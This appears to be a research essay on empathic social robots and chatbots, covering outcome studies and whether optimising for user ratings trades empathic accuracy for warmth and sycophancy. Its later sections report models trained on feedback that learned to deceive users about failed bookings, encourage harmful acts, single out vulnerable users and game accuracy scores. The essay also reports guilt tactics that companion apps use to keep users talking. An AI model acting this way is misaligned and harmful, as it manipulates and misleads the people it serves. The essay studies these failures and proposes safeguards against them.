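In *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (2019), Alves-Oliveira and colleagues tested an empathic robot in a school. A Nao robot and pairs of children aged about 14 played a game in which they built a sustainable city. The empathic version estimated the pair's mood from signs such as facial expressions and whether they were looking at the game, and chose its remarks accordingly. It also adjusted its voice to theirs. The other version lacked these abilities but talked and gestured just as much. A third set of children played without a robot. In total, 63 children took part.

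In a single session, 25% of coded remarks counted as "meaningful conversation" with the empathic robot, compared with 12% with the plain one and 18% with no robot. This may be less of an improvement than it sounds, because the category included disagreements about another player's move, while in-depth reasoning about values, which was coded separately, didn't differ significantly. The paper reports a p-value of .05 for the overall test, but a chi-square of 9.375 with 4 degrees of freedom gives .052, which narrowly misses significance. The test also treats every remark as independent, although the remarks came from 28 groups of children.

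The robot made no significant difference to what children learned. Scores on a 12-question test about energy fell in all three conditions, from about 9.3 to between 7.9 and 8.4. In a second study, 18 children met the empathic robot four times over two months. Their average score fell from 9.0 to 6.9 after the first session and was 7.3 at the end. Scores had also fallen among children who never met a robot, so the later tests were probably harder, and the robot is unlikely to have made anyone worse at the subject. The second study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the robot helped.

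Those children also coloured in a timeline of how useful the robot had been. Of the 20 who started, 18 showed it becoming more helpful over the two months. They were judging its help with the game, which they did get better at playing, but their test scores remained below their starting level.

Most of the longer studies with older people test whether having a robot helps, not which of its qualities matter. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* cites a meta-analysis in which robots reduced depression and loneliness among care home residents, and a four-week trial in which a small robot reduced loneliness among older people living alone. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025) reviewed 26 studies, many of which reported better mood or less loneliness, but only nine measured the changes quantitatively.

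Other results are less encouraging. Rebola and Malle (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults' Acceptance of Robot Companions*, gave robotic pets to 19 people for six months and found no further drop in depression or loneliness, but both were low to begin with. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. They enjoyed talking to the robot, and four of them wanted to keep using it, but standard psychological scales showed no consistent improvement. Perhaps the scales missed something the women valued, such as having someone to say good morning to, or the women may have liked the robot even though it didn't help their symptoms.

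### Loneliness and dependence

A robot that someone wants to keep may be good company or may be taking the place of people. Satisfaction ratings can't distinguish these two cases, because a person who has come to depend on a robot will probably rate it highly.

Continued use is a slightly better guide to good outcomes. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), about 300 people used a text chatbot designed for mental health. After six weeks, they rated their bond with it 4.09 on average, on what is normally a 5-point scale. The median number of messages then fell from about 51 a week during those six weeks to 1.5 a week from then until six months, and to zero in the second half of the year. So a strong bond at six weeks doesn't usually lead to heavy use afterward, though some of the drop came after the formal study period had ended.

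The average for the second half of the year was 14 messages a week, much higher than the median. Only 35% of people used the chatbot in that period, so those who did must have averaged about 40 a week, with some sending far more. A study of dependence should follow these people. They may be the people the chatbot helped most, or they may have had nobody else to talk to, and message counts alone can't show which.

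Attachment can also distort the ratings. One user of the exercise chatbot was afraid to criticise it in case "the bot would be mad at me", which may have made that user's feedback less honest. The same illusion that the chatbot was a person may have helped another user, who felt that a real person was watching and said this motivated her to be more active.

None of these studies found that perceived warmth predicted harm. But neither Jeong's dormitory study nor Shen's included a measure of dependence, so neither could have detected that kind of harm. A correlation between companion use and loneliness wouldn't settle the question, since lonely people have more reason to talk to a machine. Researchers would need to assign people at random to a warm or a plain robot, record how much time they spend with other people, and then take the robot away for a while. The five women in the 18-month study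 had a two-month break after a trial period, which would have been a good time to check whether they missed the robot and whether they spent more or less time with their families.

### Accuracy, perception and outcome in the same people

To find out whether accuracy or perceived empathy better predicts a benefit, researchers have to measure all three in the same people. No robot study appears to have done so.

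| Study | Machine | Accuracy scored against | Perception | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockwood and colleagues | Robot | People's own reports | Enjoyment and comfort | None |
| Hong and colleagues | Robot | People's own reports | Preference, trust, likeability | None |
| Buracchio and colleagues | Robot | Annotators' labels | Perceived empathy | None |
| Jeong and colleagues | Robot | Not scored | Working alliance | Wellbeing, mood, readiness to change |
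| Shen and colleagues | Robot | Not scored | Perceived empathy | Social connection after two weeks |
| *Empathic Robot for Group Learning* | Robot | Not scored | Helpfulness | Test scores over two months |
| Li, Liang and colleagues | Text | Not scored | Empathy and trust | Reported steps over six weeks |

The missing measure would not have been hard to add. Jeong and colleagues already recorded video and sound in every session, and found that students who talked more and looked less angry tended to improve more in wellbeing. They tested many features, so some of these links are probably due to chance. If each student had also privately rated their mood before Jibo asked about their day, the researchers could have scored the robot's guesses and checked whether students whose moods it guessed accurately improved more than students who merely liked it.

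The difficulty is recruiting enough participants. A study needs about 66 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .34, like the one between perceived empathy and social connection. If accuracy matters no more with robots than it does in couples, where its correlation with satisfaction was .134, the study needs about 435. Jeong and colleagues had 20 robots, so at two weeks per student, testing that many would have taken them most of a year. A company with a few hundred robots already in people's homes could collect the same data in about a month.

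## Which measure optimisation pressure favours

A company with robots in people's homes can collect ratings and usage logs at almost no cost, so it is more likely to use them than to ask hundreds of users for private reports of their feelings. Ratings and logs mostly measure how much people like the robot. If the company uses them to train or choose its software, warmth will tend to improve faster than accuracy, and accuracy may get worse. Experiments on language models, which now drive many robots, support parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have tested all of it on a robot.

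### What a company can measure cheaply

| Signal | Cost | What it mostly tracks | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after a conversation | Low | Perceived warmth, or perceived empathy if the question asks about it | Agreeing with the user, politeness |
| Smiles and laughter on camera | Low | Amusement | Nerves, politeness |
| Session length | Low | Engagement | Making it awkward to leave |
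| Return visits | Low | Habit, perceived usefulness | Having nobody else to talk to |
| Subscription renewals | Low | Value to whoever pays | Forgetting to cancel |
| Private report of feelings, compared with the robot's guess | High | Empathic accuracy | Influencing the report |
| Loneliness, symptoms or exercise months later | High | Outcome | Other changes in the person's life |

The last two are hard to use because the nurse will soon tire of recording how she feels before the robot speaks, and later outcomes are known too late to help developers choose between versions of the software.

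Session length is easy to record, but it can be a very poor guide to what users want. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) analysed 1,200 real farewells on popular companion apps. In 37% of them, the app answered with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something, and these tactics kept people talking after they had meant to leave. A robot that made the nurse feel guilty about going to bed would also get longer sessions. Subscriptions have a similar problem. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companion platforms that are developing ways to charge for interaction, such as limits on dialogue, so a payment may partly measure how much someone minds being cut off.

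Robot researchers have used signals of this kind for years. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a Reeti robot that learned from its listeners' laughs and smiles which jokes, sounds and grimaces to use. This method makes sense for telling jokes, but in a robot meant to comfort people it would count a smile that hides distress as a success.

### Choosing the best of 100 versions

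Suppose a company builds 100 versions of its software and keeps the one with the highest average user rating. Accuracy and warmth vary independently across the versions, and both are measured in standard deviations from the average version. Each version's average user rating equals its warmth plus 0.2 times its accuracy.

The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected gain on either quality is 2.51 times that quality's correlation with the rating. If *r* is the correlation between warmth and accuracy, then

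gain in accuracy = 2.51 × (0.2 + *r*) / √(1.04 + 0.4*r*)

When *r* is zero, the winning version gains about 0.5 standard deviations in accuracy and 2.5 in warmth. Accuracy improves only because it contributes slightly to the rating.

Now suppose that warmer versions tend to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.3. This could happen if careful inference takes computing time and the resulting pauses make the robot seem cold. The winner is still about 2.5 standard deviations warmer than average, but its accuracy is about 0.26 standard deviations below average. If engineers repeated the exercise four more times, each time making 100 variants of the latest winner with as much variation as before, accuracy would end up about 1.3 standard deviations below where it started.

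| What the company selects on | No correlation: warmth | No correlation: accuracy | Correlation of −0.3: warmth | Correlation of −0.3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | +2.46 | +0.49 | +2.46 | −0.26 |
| Accuracy alone | 0 | +2.51 | −0.75 | +2.51 |
| Warmth and accuracy, weighted equally | +1.77 | +1.77 | +1.48 | +1.48 |

The weight of 0.2 and the correlation of −0.3 are assumptions, and nobody appears to have measured either for a robot. Under the formula, selecting on ratings lowers accuracy whenever the correlation is negative and larger in size than the weight, so a weight of 0.5 would turn the loss into a gain of about 0.5 standard deviations. If good engineers tend to build robots that are both warm and accurate, the correlation is positive. At +0.3, with the weight still at 0.2, selecting on ratings would raise accuracy by almost 1.2 standard deviations.

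Surveying more users per version doesn't solve the problem. Random noise in the ratings shrinks both changes by the same proportion, so reducing that noise makes both changes larger without altering their direction.

### Training language models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, provide the best evidence that warmth and accuracy can conflict. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the content. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the models on trivia, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

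On average, the warm models' error rates were 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. (The paper's abstract speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions run from 4.9 to 8.6, so the larger figures presumably describe particular models and conditions.)

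A control experiment makes warmth the likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models did nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. A company that ran only the standard tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

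These results are worrying for a robot that comforts people, because its users are often sad when they ask questions. But the results concern facts, whereas users are the authority on their own feelings. If the nurse says she is exhausted, a robot that agrees with her is right. Reluctance to contradict people would reduce empathic accuracy mainly when what they say aloud differs from what they would report privately. The nurse may say "I'm fine" because she doesn't want to talk about the ward, and a robot that has learned never to question a user would record her as fine. Researchers could test this by giving the original and warm models conversations in which people hid their feelings but reported them afterwards.

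The study also didn't train the models on users' ratings, so it didn't test whether those ratings would push a system towards warmth. It does support the assumption that the correlation can be negative, at least for factual accuracy.

### What users reward

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, which is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. They found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given Reddit posts about conflicts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

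In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. If the nurse had quarrelled with her husband, she would rate a robot higher for endorsing what she had done, even though that robot would be more likely to prolong the quarrel.

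The word "dependence" in the paper's title is too strong, because people reported only whether they intended to come back. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show whether people were rewarding approval or punishing criticism.

Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues complicates the selection example. It varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style alone had no significant effect on ratings of quality, on trust or on people's intention to return. In text, people seem to have rewarded agreement more than a friendly tone. A robot's voice and posture may affect ratings more than friendly wording on a screen does, but a company that selects on ratings could easily get a robot that takes the user's side instead of one that is kinder.

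Optimising for scores on an empathy questionnaire may also favour sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people who saw more sycophancy in a reply consistently saw more empathy in it too. People may also fail to notice sycophancy. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to consider sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, and they enjoyed the sycophantic ones because of the validation.

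OpenAI ran into these problems with real users in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

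OpenAI had compared the update with the old model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The effect of the ratings can't be isolated, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. But the company did choose a worse version because the easily collected signals favoured it.

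### Training on simulated users

Researchers can't ethically train a model on real users until it harms them, so they use other language models to simulate users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to give more replies like those that had earned a thumbs-up.

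Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to get good ratings. When users talked about wanting to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. When a booking failed, it told users, who couldn't see the error, that the booking had succeeded. The model had already had safety training, and it found these strategies only by trying small variations on its own replies.

In a more realistic test, only 2% of simulated users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and treated everyone else properly. A robot company may therefore be unable to detect this behaviour from average scores. If the nurse's robot behaved well with 980 users out of 1,000 and badly with the 20 most dependent ones, the average accuracy and warmth would hardly change.

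Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using a second model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some cases. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. The simulated users were cruder than real people, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded, so the experiment is better evidence that training can produce such strategies than that any particular robot will learn them.

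Training on a simulated user's mood can also produce something closer to understanding. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave each simulated user a personality, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the simulator updated a score from 0 to 100 for the user's emotional state. The model's reward was the final score divided by 100.

This training raised a small model's benchmark score from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the scores of the best commercial models tested. Praise became much more frequent, as one would expect if the model had learned to please users. But another language model, used as a judge, also rated the trained model better than before at identifying what users needed. The version that wrote out its reasoning before each reply improved most on this measure, while versions without that step tended to use safe phrases such as "I'm here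 for you".

The hidden intention probably explains the improvement. A user who wants something specific will cheer up more when the model works out what it is, so the reward gives accuracy more weight. *EIBench* (2026) makes this weighting explicit. Its simulated user tracks anger and trust, and its instructions limit changes to one or two points for a generic acknowledgement but allow three to five for a reply that addresses the user's concern. The simulator is also told not to accept apologies too quickly. By contrast, *Echo-N1* (2025) trains a companion model on the sum of an empathy score and a score for seeming human, with no separate term for accuracy.

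So optimisation pressure doesn't have to favour warmth. A designer can reward accuracy by building a demanding simulated user, but real users may well accept the first kind remark. It also isn't clear how much of the trained model's insight would carry over to people. When Wang and colleagues tested their best model on more reserved simulated users, its score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A more direct test of insight would have the model guess the simulated user's emotion score at each turn, which the simulator already records.

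### Tests on robots

The closest test on a robot took place in a museum in Lincoln, England. In *Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022), a robot tour guide called Lindsey learned from visitors' engagement, which software estimated from the robot's camera. Lindsey had already given thousands of tours in a fixed order, and visitors had completed only about 18% of the tours in an early sample. The new version learned what order to show the exhibits in and when to say more about them. After a couple of months, visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits per tour, and the probability of completing a tour rose by 30%.

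This shows that optimisation pressure works on a real robot with ordinary visitors. But the reward also favoured longer tours even when engagement was low. Each action earned an average of 1/6 of a point when engagement was low and 5/6 when it was high, and never less than zero. Ten actions at low engagement therefore earned as much, on average, as two at high engagement. Visitors were free to walk away, so the longer tours probably do mean that people were more interested, but the nurse can't so easily walk away from a robot in her own living room.

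Lindsey's reward contained nothing about kindness or about what visitors felt, so the study doesn't compare warmth with accuracy. *Designing Empathetic Companions* (2025) suggests that optimising for users' ratings would favour agreeableness. It gave a Navel robot different personalities and found that only agreeableness affected perceived empathy. Users rated the agreeable robot higher for both understanding people and responding to them, and trusted it more on every measure, including capability. A company that chose between these robots by asking users which understood them better would have picked the agreeable one.

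Research on sycophantic robots has barely begun. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a review of 23 studies, collects possible measures and is meant to prepare for experiments. Until someone runs them, the argument about robots depends on the text experiments and on the assumption that people reward robots for much the same things as they reward chatbots.

### When inaccuracy costs ratings

The best reason to expect optimising for ratings to improve accuracy is that people sometimes notice mistakes. Viewers in Cramer's experiment trusted a robot less when its response didn't fit the feelings of the person it was responding to, and students who met the interview coach every week began to doubt its praise. People have many more chances to notice a robot's mistakes over a long relationship.

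Suppose one robot misreads the nurse on 30% of evenings and another on 10%, and she notices one misreading in ten. After the first evening, the chance that she has noticed at least one mistake is 3% for the worse robot and 1% for the better one, so a rating that night will hardly distinguish them. After 30 evenings, the chances are 60% and 26%. Her decision to renew the subscription could therefore depend on accuracy much more than her first rating did.

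However, a company can reduce noticed mistakes either by making the robot more accurate or by making its remarks too vague to be clearly wrong. "It sounds like a lot", for example, could suit a nurse who is tired, sad or overwhelmed by good news. Vagueness is easier to achieve than accuracy. Wang and colleagues' weaker models ended up producing stock phrases, which suggests that training readily leads to vagueness.

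Users also react worse to some kinds of pleasing than to others. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025), 224 people used a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either shifted its position to match theirs or kept its own. When the chatbot shifted its position, the complimentary version seemed less authentic and lost trust, while the neutral version gained trust. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy raised people's belief in a chatbot's integrity less when its style was warm and human-like. People seem to become suspicious when flattery is obvious. If so, selecting chatbots for user trust would remove the compliments but keep the agreement.

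A robot can also use better inference to agree with people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user already believes. A robot optimised to please may therefore become more accurate about what the nurse wants to hear. This skill would raise some accuracy scores, but it does not help her if the robot uses it only to agree with her.

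### How training can inflate an accuracy score

A company that trains its robot for accuracy instead of ratings is still optimising a proxy, because a system can raise its accuracy score without getting better at inferring what people think and feel.

The easiest way for a robot to raise its empathic accuracy score is to announce its guess before the nurse rates her tension, which influences her rating. In a study this flaw is accidental, but optimising for the score favours it, because versions of the robot that state their guesses early and confidently will score better.

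A robot can also raise its accuracy by changing the feeling it is supposed to detect. Suppose the nurse is calm on 40% of evenings and the robot always guesses "calm", so it is right 40% of the time. If it now steers every conversation towards her garden and she is calm on 80% of evenings, it is right 80% of the time without having read her feelings at all. She may be better off, in which case the company should count her calm as an outcome, not as accuracy. The same pressure could also make her worse off, because a robot could make her angry by insulting her every evening and then correctly guess "angry".

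Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that training can produce this kind of steering. In one task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks and talk users into it. The reward was a rating, but nothing in the method would prevent the same from happening with an accuracy score.

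Average accuracy can rise because users leave. If a robot model reads 50 users correctly 80% of the time and another 50 only 40% of the time, its average is 60%. If half of the second group get annoyed and return their robots, the average among the remaining users is 67%, although the software hasn't changed.

Having the nurse record her feelings before the robot speaks prevents the robot from influencing that evening's report, but it can still influence her reports on later evenings. The company therefore needs to compare each version with a constant guess based on reports from that version's users. The robot that always says "calm" then gets no credit, however often it is right. To account for people who leave, the company should score each version on everyone who started with it, for as long as they are willing to report.

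### The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools

In some places, the law prevents companies from measuring accuracy. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and posture, and don't count general monitoring of stress at work as a medical reason.

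The ban doesn't apply to the nurse's robot because it is in her living room. If her hospital put the same robot in the staff room, the robot could not use her face or tone of voice to decide whether she was sad. It could probably still infer that she was tired, because the Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. The robot that played a city-building game with schoolchildren and estimated their mood from their faces would be hard to sell to a European school today, but the Nao that guessed students' emotions from the words of their answers would probably be allowed.

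The ban has a good purpose, because an employee can't easily refuse a robot that the employer has installed, and might reasonably worry about who sees its guesses. But it also removes the inference that an accuracy score requires. The company may still ask staff how much they like the robot, and the robot may still turn towards them and speak softly, so the data that can be legally collected in these settings mostly measure warmth.

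The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so a university could still compare a robot's guesses with employees' private reports. A company that wants to check a product already in use can't rely on that exemption. It could test the robot in people's homes, but a nurse who hides her feelings from her manager may be harder to read at work. It could also limit the robot to inferring feelings from people's words. Earlier experiments on human perceivers suggest that this may reduce accuracy less than one would expect, but the robot would miss cues such as a shaking voice when someone says "I'm fine".

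### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to keep the private reports that measure accuracy out of training. If they also feed the reward, the system can learn to influence them, and the company has no independent check on accuracy. The reports should go into a separate log that neither the robot nor the training software can read. Using the reports to choose between versions also inflates the winner's score. If 100 versions were equally accurate, the best would still score about 2.5 standard errors above average by luck, so the company needs to test the winner again on new users.

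Each version's warmth and accuracy scores should be published separately, because a single "empathy" score would hide that a version had gained 2.5 standard deviations of one and lost 0.26 of the other. In the selection example, weighting the two equally when they are independent lowers warmth by about 0.7 standard deviations and raises accuracy by almost 1.3. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They add that nobody knows yet whether this would preserve both.

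*FIGS* (2026) tries to measure sycophancy in language models without penalising empathy. When the researchers varied which model played the user, each assistant's sycophancy score barely changed (DeepSeek's, for example, stayed between 38% and 42%). But on the benchmark's other measure, the assistants failed much more often when a stronger model played the user. A company could therefore make its robot look better by testing it with weaker simulated users, so it should say which simulator it used.

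Averages may hide harm to a few people. The company should therefore publish the empathic accuracy and perceived warmth scores for the worst-served tenth of users, and have someone read a sample of the robot's conversations with the people who use it most. Williams and colleagues found that general tests for sycophancy and toxicity may miss a model that misbehaves only with certain users.

Both scores should be checked against whether people are better off later. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, but satisfaction can also come from dependence. Loneliness, symptoms and time spent with other people are better measures. They are too slow for comparing 100 versions, and detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations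 between just two takes nearly 800 people. A company could use the quick scores to find two good candidates, assign users to them at random, and wait six months before deciding which to keep.

Finally, the robot can ask when it is unsure. Suppose it is confident on 60% of evenings and right on 90% of those, but right on only half of the rest. If it always acts on its guess, it misreads the nurse on 26% of evenings. If it says "Are you tired, or is something wrong?" on the uncertain evenings and she answers honestly, it misreads her on 6%. The company should still record the guess the robot made before asking, or a robot that asked every night would get a perfect accuracy score. It should also keep the rule for when to ask fixed during training, because some users will find the question irritating after a long shift, and a robot trained on their ratings would soon stop asking it.
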